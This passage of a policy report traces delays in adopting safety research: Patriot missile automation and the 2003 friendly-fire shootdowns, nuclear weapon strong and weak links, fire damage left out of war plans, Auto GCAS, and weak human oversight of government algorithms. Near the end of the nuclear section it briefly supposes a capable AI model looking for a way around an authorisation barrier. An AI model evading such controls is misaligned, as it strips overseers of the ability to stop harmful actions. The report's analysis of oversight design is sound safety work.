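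The Army's official channel for such warnings, a programme called MANPRINT, was not much help either. The Army had set it up in the mid-1980s to make sure that equipment suited the soldiers who would use it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed the programme's assessments of the system and found no discussion of supervisory control or the expertise it demands. The assessors had kept checking displays and controls and collecting users' opinions while the operator's job changed from working the system to supervising it. Some tests revealed problems with human performance, but officials usually labelled these as training issues to fix later and rarely fixed them.

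Meanwhile the Army moved further from Hawley's advice. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

### The two shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Patriot crews were allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and this crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to do so.

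Afterwards, some commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the control system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. This improvised safeguard contributed to the next accident, which began when radar interference produced a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

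An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because he believed the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, so the two shootdowns made up 18% of the total. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counts nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles plus the two aircraft, but in 2017 he calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements". The 2011 count is almost certainly right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, also counted nine missiles, and the Tornado was never classified as a ballistic missile.

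The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Safeguard's designers did not have to plan for such a ratio. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but there were so few real missiles that this rate still produced two false targets for every nine real ones.

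Accounts also conflict over which mode the crews were using. In a 2011 letter, Hawley treats both shootdowns as failures of automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery that hit the Tornado was in "autonomous mode", but the phrase referred to its communications, not how it fired. If an operator approved one of the shots, a ban on automatic mode would not have prevented it, and the case for better training is stronger.

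### The Air Force's restriction and its cost

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, responded fastest. After the second shootdown, it barred crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement.

The restriction protected pilots immediately and required no new equipment or training. But it also took Patriot "out of the fight", Hawley writes, because a ballistic missile can land before permission arrives. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, and by luck, according to Hawley, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none of them did any damage, which is consistent with his account. The restriction therefore left a gap in the defence that Iraq did not exploit. In a heavier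 missile attack, the same rule could have led to more deaths than the shootdowns did. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

Hawley regards this as a pattern. In his letter he predicted that when an automated weapon makes a shocking mistake, leaders who had trusted it too much will restrict it so tightly that it is of little use.

### General Vane's question and the follow-up

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boards of inquiry had already examined the accidents minute by minute. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable.

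Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. In October 2004 they briefed Vane, recommending that the Army redesign Patriot's automation and chain of command so that soldiers really made the decisions to fire, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required.

The work then continued for five years. The officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked for detailed reports on design and training. When Vane left in 2005, his successor, Robert Lennox, extended the project so that the researchers could help carry out the recommendations. Few of the studies in the previous section had this much senior support.

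The Army added a feature to Patriot called Weapon Safe. It did what crews had tried to do with standby, but operators now had to consent explicitly to each engagement, and making a launcher ready no longer amounted to an order to fire. The Army also tested a battalion-level coordination centre, modelled on the ones aboard Navy cruisers, so that the decision to fire would not be left to two people in a van. By 2017 it had added further oversight to the chain of command, and trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army has accepted that the system is not always right.

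The Army changed its training less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which trainees work through cases chosen to stretch them while experts correct their mistakes. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit took the course, with positive results. Units could then buy the stand-alone trainers, but Armed Forces Journal reported little follow-up on the teaching method, which the researchers considered the most important part. Results from one unit also could not show whether the method would prevent an accident as rare as a shootdown.

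By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but the courses weren't much longer and postings were still short. Hawley's team had found that an operator needs several years of full-time work just to reach a competent middle level. Two wars were making turnover worse at the time, but much of it came from the way the personnel system normally worked.

The lag therefore depends on which change one counts. Weapon Safe existed by early 2011, at most six and a half years after the briefing to Vane and 19 years after the 1992 paper. The Army had still not lengthened training and postings when Hawley published his account in 2017, 25 years after the paper.

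### Why equipment changed more easily

The Army wrote new Patriot software to fix faults discovered in 2003, and the software was tested in 2006. In the months before the test, Hawley's team saw soldiers complete their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft occurred again, as did the lost and confused radar tracks that cause them.

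When a test finds a fault in equipment, Army rules require the programme manager to submit a "get well" plan before the equipment can go to units. An independent evaluator then monitors progress. A training fault has to go to other commands, one that runs the schools and others that run the units. In 2006 the evaluator decided it had no authority to give those commands a task. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to acknowledge it or plan a remedy. Apparently only the Army's operations staff could order them to do so.

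This resembles the inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities. Correcting Patriot's software was already someone's job, but no one was responsible for lengthening the training course in response to a test result.

The Army's categories made matters worse because test planners treated soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, separate from how well the system worked. Eden's theory predicts this kind of blind spot. Hawley reports that his colleagues were under enormous pressure to support releasing the software on a promise of later fixes. The formal request for release mostly ignored the human problems, even though the Army's own evaluators had concluded that the software required more of operators than the training standard provided.

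Rosen's theory also fits this case fairly well. Vane and Lennox had influence within air defence, and most of the changes that followed were ones that air defence officers and equipment managers could make themselves. The wider Army controlled the rules on postings. Changing them would have affected soldiers' careers, and nobody with power over those careers appears to have pushed for it. Posen's theory explains the timing better, since nothing changed until the Army had suffered an embarrassing failure. Civilian leaders had an outside report to support them, but there is little sign that they made the Army act.

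Another obstacle, according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), was soldiers' own lack of motivation to develop as air defence professionals. They had little reason to, because a crew that could perform the standard drills was certified and joined the rotation whether or not its members understood what the computer was doing.

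### How far the record supports Hawley

Hawley gave the 1992 warning, investigated the accidents and then spent years promoting his own remedies. Most of what outsiders know about the Army's response comes from him, so his account is worth checking against those of people with less at stake.

The Defense Science Board is the best check. It finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley briefed Vane, and its published list of briefings includes none from his laboratory. It agreed that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions of the 2003 war, and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also wanted operators to have more control, with changes to displays, software and training to support this.

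But the panel listed two other failings first. The system that lets an aircraft identify itself by answering a coded radio signal "performed very poorly". Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships also did not reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The panel still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall.

British investigators likewise found several causes. Caplin (2004), a defence minister reporting the Royal Air Force inquiry to Parliament, said that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment contributed to the accident. FlightGlobal reported that the crew thought the equipment was working. The inquiry also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. Hawley's account is consistent with these findings but gives less attention to identification equipment than either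 outside inquiry did.

The identification failure also suggests that equipment is not always easy to fix. Many exercises had already revealed the fault, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to repair it. It probably went unrepaired because it involved aircraft and air defences across several services, so no single programme manager had to produce a plan. The most important factor seems to have been whether a particular office had to respond, which was usually the case for equipment faults but not for training faults.

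The Army board is a weaker check because its reports are secret. Hawley and his colleagues made its harshest lines public, including the criticism of "rote drills" and the remark that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Even if these quotations are accurate, they may not represent the reports as a whole.

Hawley's view of Army training has support from J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, whose office is independent of the Army. After a later Patriot test, Gilmore wrote that the system needed operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". According to his office, DOT&E, the next major software test ran from May 2012 to January 2013. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

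He also criticizes his own profession. In his 2007 review, he writes that MANPRINT specialists, as well as contractors and testers, "missed the elephants in the middle of the room". This suggests he wasn't only trying to blame the Army for ignoring experts. It also means the Army's official experts gave it much less warning than the 1992 paper alone would suggest.

### The Navy's Aegis system

Aegis, which defends Navy ships, can do almost everything that Patriot can, including firing automatically. Kahn and colleagues compared the two systems function by function and found that they differed mainly in how each service used them. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, even when the system can do it alone. The Navy also warns sailors in training that parts of the system can fail. The Army, by contrast, built its doctrine and drills around trusting Patriot.

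The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and fired.

The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on very few accidents, and a ship has more people to spare than a van. Part of the evidence for the Navy's caution is a training manual from 1991, three years after the disaster, so it cannot show what the Navy taught beforehand. The manual's guidance is not always cautious, either. Crews who are short of time are supposed to assume that a contact is hostile if it fails to give the correct identification signal, and a crew following that rule could have shot down the Tornado too.

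The research the Navy did afterwards is probably more useful to other agencies. It lasted more than ten years and examined how crews make decisions, according to *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007). The researchers concluded that good decisions depend on knowing what is happening, which marginally skilled operators cannot manage however good their displays are. They also found that crews need team practice in adapting to ambiguous situations. These conclusions closely resemble what Hawley's team later recommended for Patriot. The MANPRINT documents that Hawley reviewed never mention the Vincennes, although specialist journals had discussed it widely.

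### What Patriot crews said in 2019

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for an Army research institute in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). Each person ranked eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, giving eight points to the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, averaging 6.9 points. Automation bias ranked seventh, averaging 3.0.

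The soldiers said the Army now stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the computer's recommendation on whether to fire. This is weak evidence that the crews had learned the lesson of 2003, since people who trust a machine too much may not notice that they do, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone accepted a wrong recommendation. The technical specialists who knew Patriot best worried about automation bias more than the others did, although the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

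The two rankings are also connected, because an operator who does not know how a fault or a changed setting affects the display has little basis for doubting it. Drzymala and colleagues found that the Army still taught and graded system operation mainly as procedures. Soldiers picked up much of their deeper knowledge on their own, often on deployment, when they had time with the equipment. The researchers recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and grading their supervision skills directly, instead of only checking whether a crew hit the missile and spared the friendly aircraft. The operators they interviewed averaged 2.9 years with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers.

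## How long did earlier weapon and aircraft safety research wait for adoption?

The Army was slow to act on research on Patriot, and other safety findings also waited years for adoption. US engineers knew by 1973 how to make older nuclear bombs safer in a fire, but the government did not start modifying them until 1984. Fighter pilots waited 16 years for a system that had already pulled a test aircraft away from the ground. Nuclear war planners heard in 1960 that they were not accounting for fire damage, and three decades later they decided to keep leaving it out. Each delay had a different cause, and some related changes happened quickly.

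### Keeping a nuclear bomb from exploding in an accident

In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, a single switch that stayed off prevented one of them from exploding at full force. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel that Drell chaired, reproduces these limits.

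Older weapons could not reliably meet the second limit because heat changes how electrical parts behave. A circuit board that normally insulates can char and start to conduct, and melted solder can reconnect a broken circuit. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, burned and crushed components and found they could not predict what the damaged circuits would do.

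Their solution, which they developed by 1972, did not require them to predict it. It has three parts:

1. A barrier surrounds the electrical parts that set off the weapon and keeps out stray current.
2. Power can pass through the barrier only by way of two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator. The other closes only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight to a target, such as a particular spin.
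3. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode, such as a capacitor. It is designed to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the weapon before it can defeat the switches.

Tests gave the engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate the weapon in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is Walske's limit. But a very hot fire might defeat both links at once, so the design also needs a weak link.

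The Drell panel called the system "relatively simple and inexpensive". It first entered service in 1977, in a new version of the B61 bomb, five years after Sandia developed it. Adding it to older bombs took much longer.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried and concluded that they needed urgent attention. Many of them were on bombers parked beside runways, ready to take off at short notice.

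Peurifoy's own managers turned him down first. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes a February 1974 briefing where reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents argued that modifying old weapons would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace them, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Peurifoy and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, brought the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons. He did not take it up either.

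Fowler then put the warning in a letter to Graves, dated 15 November 1974. The letter, which Sandia later reprinted in its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, concerned the safety of "Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". According to Stevens, it recommended modifying or retiring seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. In the meantime, it recommended telling the Secretary of Defense about the risk and keeping loaded aircraft ready only for missions that national security absolutely required.

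Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions" in the form of demands for detailed safety studies. But he also praises the quality of the main study, which the Pentagon approved in May 1975, so it was more than a way to stall. It examined the whole stockpile and gave the engineers a common method for rating how each weapon would respond to an accident. However, it did not require anyone to modify a weapon by a certain date.

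Meanwhile, Stan Spray, a Sandia engineer, gave visitors a briefing in which he showed them scorched parts from his tests and from real accidents. Graves and Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, reacted angrily to it. By Stevens's count, about 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990.

New weapons were easier to change because Peurifoy's directorate designed them, and he could insist on the new safety system. The military held the weapons already in service, so modifying those required the armed services to give them up for a time and two departments to agree on a budget. The Patriot case had a similar division between software and training.

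### Why the armed services resisted

Officers had several reasons to put off the work. The Drell panel found that the programme for improving old weapons gave priority to producing new ones. Pentagon policy called for as much safety as operational requirements allowed, and the services decided what those requirements were. The services also kept older weapons that did not meet the 1968 limits because they expected to replace them. The argument that replacements were coming had helped defeat Peurifoy inside Sandia in 1974, but many of the old weapons were still there 16 years later.

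Officials also disagreed about who should judge safety. Stevens recalls an Army safety officer who openly rejected any role for Sandia or its parent department once the military had custody of a weapon. The service that used a weapon always chaired the board that reviewed it, and most board members reported to that service. The Drell panel called this a career conflict of interest.

Some safety measures did reduce a weapon's performance. Insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by accident than ordinary explosive, but it has about two-thirds of the energy per pound. When the Navy chose a warhead for its Trident II missile in 1983, the safer explosive would have meant smaller warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The Navy chose ordinary explosive. By 1990, about a quarter of the stockpile had the safer explosive and about half had the strong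 and weak links. The links cost little and hardly affected performance, so lost performance cannot explain why the other half lacked them.

The safety record of the existing weapons, which their supporters could also cite, is too short to show that the weapons met Walske's limit of one in a million. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the physicist Ray Kidder called the record perfect as far as nuclear explosions were concerned, since there had been no accidental one in 45 years. There were roughly 30 serious accidents between 1950 and 1968. If none of 30 similar accidents causes an explosion, the usual statistical method can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 10% per accident.

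Robert Barker, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons in the late 1980s, insisted that safety studies estimate the probability of an accident. Sandia's engineers replied that nobody could reliably quantify how a burned circuit would behave. The Drell panel sided mostly with the engineers. It wanted those who said a weapon was safe to have to prove it, not just point to a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

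### What finally changed, and what the Drell panel added

Sandia worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert, more than any other weapon. Fire was the main danger, because crews regularly started the engines during drills with the missiles on board. A White House task force complained in 1985 that the government had taken until 1984 to begin modifying any weapons. The missile stayed on alert after another review warned in 1988 that "attention to safety has waned".

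In April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn promised to raise the matter with the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins. That led to a July briefing for Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, and to two safety studies. Stevens says that Peurifoy's boss at first refused to approve his travel to the meeting.

The dispute became public in May 1990. Energy officials told senators that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported. The *Washington Post* then revealed that the Pentagon had decided to keep the SRAM-A on alert. In June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter, Cheney ordered the missiles off the bombers.

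Congress had only just appointed the Drell panel, and its report came out in December, so the panel did not cause this decision. The report broadened the issue from one missile to the whole stockpile. It recommended strong and weak links for every weapon, and "red teams" of experts who would look for dangers that the designers had missed and could take their concerns directly to cabinet level. In 1991 the two secretaries adopted one recommendation by signing a joint statement on the importance of weapon safety. By the mid-1990s the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns, largely by retiring the weapons, according to Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*.

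The end of the Cold War probably mattered as much as the engineers' persistence. With less fear of a sudden Soviet attack, the Air Force gave up less by taking a missile off alert, and cuts to the arsenal removed old weapons without the expense of modifying them. Stevens credits perseverance, knowledge of the system, luck and a leak to the press. He is not a neutral source, since he ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and worked closely with Peurifoy, but the panel confirms the most important dates.

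Some of the gains did not last. In 1989 the government set up a committee to bring weapon safety problems to senior officials, but in 1994 it merged the committee into a more general one. Stevens thought the merger left safety secondary to more urgent business.

### A faster response in 1972

The same officials could act quickly when a weapon had not yet entered service. In May 1972 an Army safety committee concluded that the Safeguard missile defence system, whose control logic Patriot later borrowed, did not adequately protect its warheads from accidental explosion. The Army's project office disputed this and appealed to Walske. According to Stevens, Walske saw that the Army had loosened the limit he had set himself four years earlier, and he ordered a special technical review.

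A Sandia analyst, Jack Hickman, then found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of one of Safeguard's two missiles. The Army corrected that flaw before deployment. It had no time to fix some other problems, so it accepted an inconvenient rule that crews could not connect the nuclear warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo.

The evidence in the Safeguard case was no stronger than Peurifoy's would be a year later. But Safeguard had to pass a safety study before it could be deployed, and the official who had written the standard was still in office. By 1990, almost none of the weapons on alert met those two conditions.

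### Why war planners left out fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings with blast (a wave of high-pressure air) and with heat, which starts fires over a wide area. The fires can merge into a firestorm that burns everything inside it. For decades, US planners counted only blast when they calculated how many weapons they needed to destroy a target.

In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden traces the omission of fire damage to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers who wanted to destroy particular buildings needed to know how much pressure would knock each one down. By the early 1950s their analysts gave every type of target a "vulnerability number" for predicting blast damage, but they had no such number for fire. In a 1953 test, engineers made a wooden house highly resistant to fire so they could measure the blast's effect on it.

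The government had been warned about fire damage. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) includes a 1952 study for the Air Force predicting that a five-megaton bomb would cause a firestorm up to four miles away. In late 1960 the head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, and President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, both criticised the first national nuclear war plan for counting only blast damage. Kistiakowsky thought the plan's demands would lead to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". The Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, agreed that the plan needed work, but he was about to leave office.

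The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and were therefore not worth planning for. As Eden's theory of organisational frames predicts, they treated the military's lack of research on fire as a reason to leave fire out of their plans.

In 1983 Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent most of his career studying blast, and his colleague Richard Small reported to the Pentagon's nuclear research agency that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Brode's team spent the rest of the decade developing a method for planners to do this. The method was close to adoption when Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the work in the early 1990s. He told Eden that "fire is gravy," meaning that it only added to the destruction and didn't need to be measured.

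Colley's reasoning made sense if the only aim was to be sure of destroying a target, because any damage from fire was then a bonus. But planners also used the estimates to decide how many weapons they needed. In *City on Fire* (2004), Eden argues that leaving out fire allowed them to demand a far larger arsenal than necessary. It would also have led them to underestimate how many civilians an attack would kill.

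### Objections to Eden's account

In a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) objected that earlier planners had a sound reason to leave out mass fires, because no reliable way to calculate them existed until the 1980s. He also thought Eden mistook ordinary bureaucratic inertia for a conspiracy.

His other objection was that Eden's main example exaggerates the importance of fire. She describes a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. A bomb that explodes higher up does blast damage over a wider area, because the wave that bounces off the ground strengthens the original one. To compare two bombs fairly, their heights should follow the cube root of their explosive power:

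h₁ ÷ h₂ = (W₁ ÷ W₂)^(1/3)

The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet, and Eden's bomb is about 20 times as powerful. Scaling that height by the cube root of 20, about 2.7, gives roughly 4,900 feet. At 1,500 feet, the blast would not reach as far as a competent planner would want, and fire would look more dominant than it should.

This weakens a particular comparison more than it weakens the general claim. Zimmerman himself writes that the largest weapons are mainly useful for starting fires. Eden's figures also vary with what she measures. FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her saying that a firestorm would reach two to five times as far as blast damage, while Burr cites her "very conservative" estimate that fire doubles the damage.

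Brode defended Eden in a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*. He wrote that surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had recorded fire damage in detail, that the damage matched modern predictions, and that fire had sometimes annoyed the surveyors because it made blast damage harder to assess. In his own *Book Review on Fire* (2005), Zimmerman apologised for getting Eden's bomb sizes and heights wrong, and conceded that perhaps he should not have said she saw a conspiracy. He also acknowledged her evidence that the planning agencies had not changed in five decades, even after they received good new information.

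The lack of a reliable method is therefore a fair defence of the planners of 1961, but not of those who cancelled the work after Brode had produced one. When such a method could first have existed is less certain. Brode told Eden that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958, but he invented the method and may be optimistic. The sociologist David Cunningham (2005), in another review titled *Whole World on Fire*, noted that readers might think Eden relies too much on a few central people. After the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, nobody could check the predictions with a full-scale experiment.

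### A jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or focus so much on a target that they forget their altitude. A warning is no use to a pilot who has fainted, so engineers from the US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, worked on a system that could take over the controls.

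The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time.

Engineers had worked on the idea since the 1980s and showed that it worked on a modified F-16 in 1998. The Air Force began installing it on operational F-16s in 2014. The delay was partly technical, because older F-16s had analogue flight computers that could not run the software. The project also lacked a sponsor until 2003, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the armed services to halve their accident rates within two years. The order brought money and senior support to a system whose only purpose was to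 prevent crashes.

Pilots objected that a computer might take over the controls during a dogfight or a low attack run, when a sudden climb could get them killed. Many had also learned to ignore earlier ground warnings because of false alarms. The designers responded with three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions, which was the system's purpose.

Because of this order, the system waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so pilots rarely notice it in normal flying. This delay means it cannot prevent some crashes that an earlier intervention would. The designers accepted this because pilots would soon have switched off a system that annoyed them.

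The first save came within months, over Syria in late 2014. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot over Arizona who had fainted in a turn and was diving at supersonic speed. The Air Force now credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. Had the Air Force installed the system a few years after the 1998 tests, it would probably have saved more pilots.

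### The lags compared

| Finding | First response | Adoption | Lag | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links for nuclear weapons, 1972 | Sandia designs them into new weapons | First new bomb, 1977 | 5 years | Crashes and the 1968 risk limits |
| Older bombs need the same protection, 1973 | Sandia managers oppose the plan, February 1974 | First modifications, 1984; about half the stockpile protected by 1990 | 11 years to the first | No single event on record |
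| Aircraft on alert carry unsafe weapons, November 1974 | Joint safety study, May 1975 | SRAM-A off alert, June 1990 | More than 15 years | Senate testimony and press reports |
| War plans omit fire damage, 1960 | Planners call firestorms unpredictable, June 1961 | None; research cancelled in the early 1990s | No adoption after 30 years | None |
| Auto GCAS works in flight, 1998 | Further development | F-16s from 2014 | 16 years | The 2003 order to halve accidents |

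Patriot's lag of up to 19 years for an equipment change is long but not out of line with these cases. The table cannot show how long such research usually takes to be adopted, because historians and campaigners mostly write about long delays. Few people outside Sandia would know about Safeguard's flaw if Stevens had not recorded it. The Drell panel also mentions that the government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells after discovering a serious problem, but that episode has attracted much less attention than the SRAM-A.

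Similar delays would do more damage with AI systems because the evidence goes out of date. A bomb that was unsafe in a fire in 1974 was still unsafe in 1990, so Spray's burned circuit boards stayed relevant throughout the campaign. An AI model may change several times a year. An agency that takes two years to respond to a test may be responding to a model it no longer uses, while the current one has faults that nobody has tested for. Officials also have a better excuse to wait than Sandia's managers had when they pointed to the next generation of bombs, since the next version of a model may really fix the problem.

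Auto GCAS was easier to test than a frontier model is. Its engineers could keep the software unchanged, fly it repeatedly against known terrain and count the false alarms. Earlier test results are only a rough guide to how a general-purpose model will behave after an update, so an agency would need to repeat the important tests each time.

The strong links suggest a way to rely less on such tests. Sandia's engineers did not know what a burned circuit would do, so they cut it off from the power it needed to do harm. An agency can likewise prevent an AI system from firing a weapon or making a payment without separate authorisation, and can keep that barrier in place when the model changes. Unlike a fire, however, a capable model might look for a way around the barrier, so the agency would have to keep testing the barrier even if it never changed.

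## Why do governments still rely on human oversight that research finds weak?

Most government systems keep a machine from acting alone by requiring a person's separate authorisation. For example, a judge reads a risk score before setting bail, or an officer approves targets that software has proposed. Many laws and policies let agencies use an AI system only if somebody checks its output. Researchers have repeatedly found that people are bad at this kind of checking, yet governments keep requiring it in new rules.

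### Green's review of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, court rulings and official guides from around the world. He found them through news stories, academic work and his own searches, so the sample consists of well-known policies and may not be typical of human oversight policies in general.

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
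|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | EU data protection law | A token human step gets round the rule |
| Stress a person's freedom to override the machine | 14 | Risk scores in US courts | People often override at the wrong times |
| Require "meaningful" human review | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | Nobody defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients seldom help |

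Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not cover most of the systems that cause public concern, such as those used in courts and child welfare offices, because a person already makes the final decision there. The restrictions also give agencies a reason to add an employee who approves every output.

Letting people override an algorithm is a more serious safeguard, but only if they can tell when it is wrong. Green cites experiments in which people rejected accurate recommendations and accepted inaccurate ones. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. How many people judges should detain depends partly on how one weighs liberty against public safety, but the racial difference is harder to defend.

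Policies that call for "meaningful" review usually specify that the reviewer should have the authority to disagree, understand the system, and have all the relevant information. Reviewers in most of these settings already have that authority. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer sometimes made people trust the algorithm more, even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted in studies where people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

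Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why checking a good machine is so difficult. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also spoils a share *f* of its right ones. The final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

and the review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half of those errors, the review helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers. If the tool improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who was useful with the old tool could therefore make the new one worse. The formula treats all errors as equal, though, and preventing one wrongful strike may be worth many needless delays.

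Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is useless if it isn't allowed to change any. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm's precision but told critics it was only a "second opinion".

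This argument is harder to prove than the one about human error, because Green shows that courts and agencies used human oversight to defend their tools, but not that they would have dropped the tools without it. His proposed remedy does not depend on proving this. He wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using the tool.

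### What experiments on automation bias found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it among about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft.

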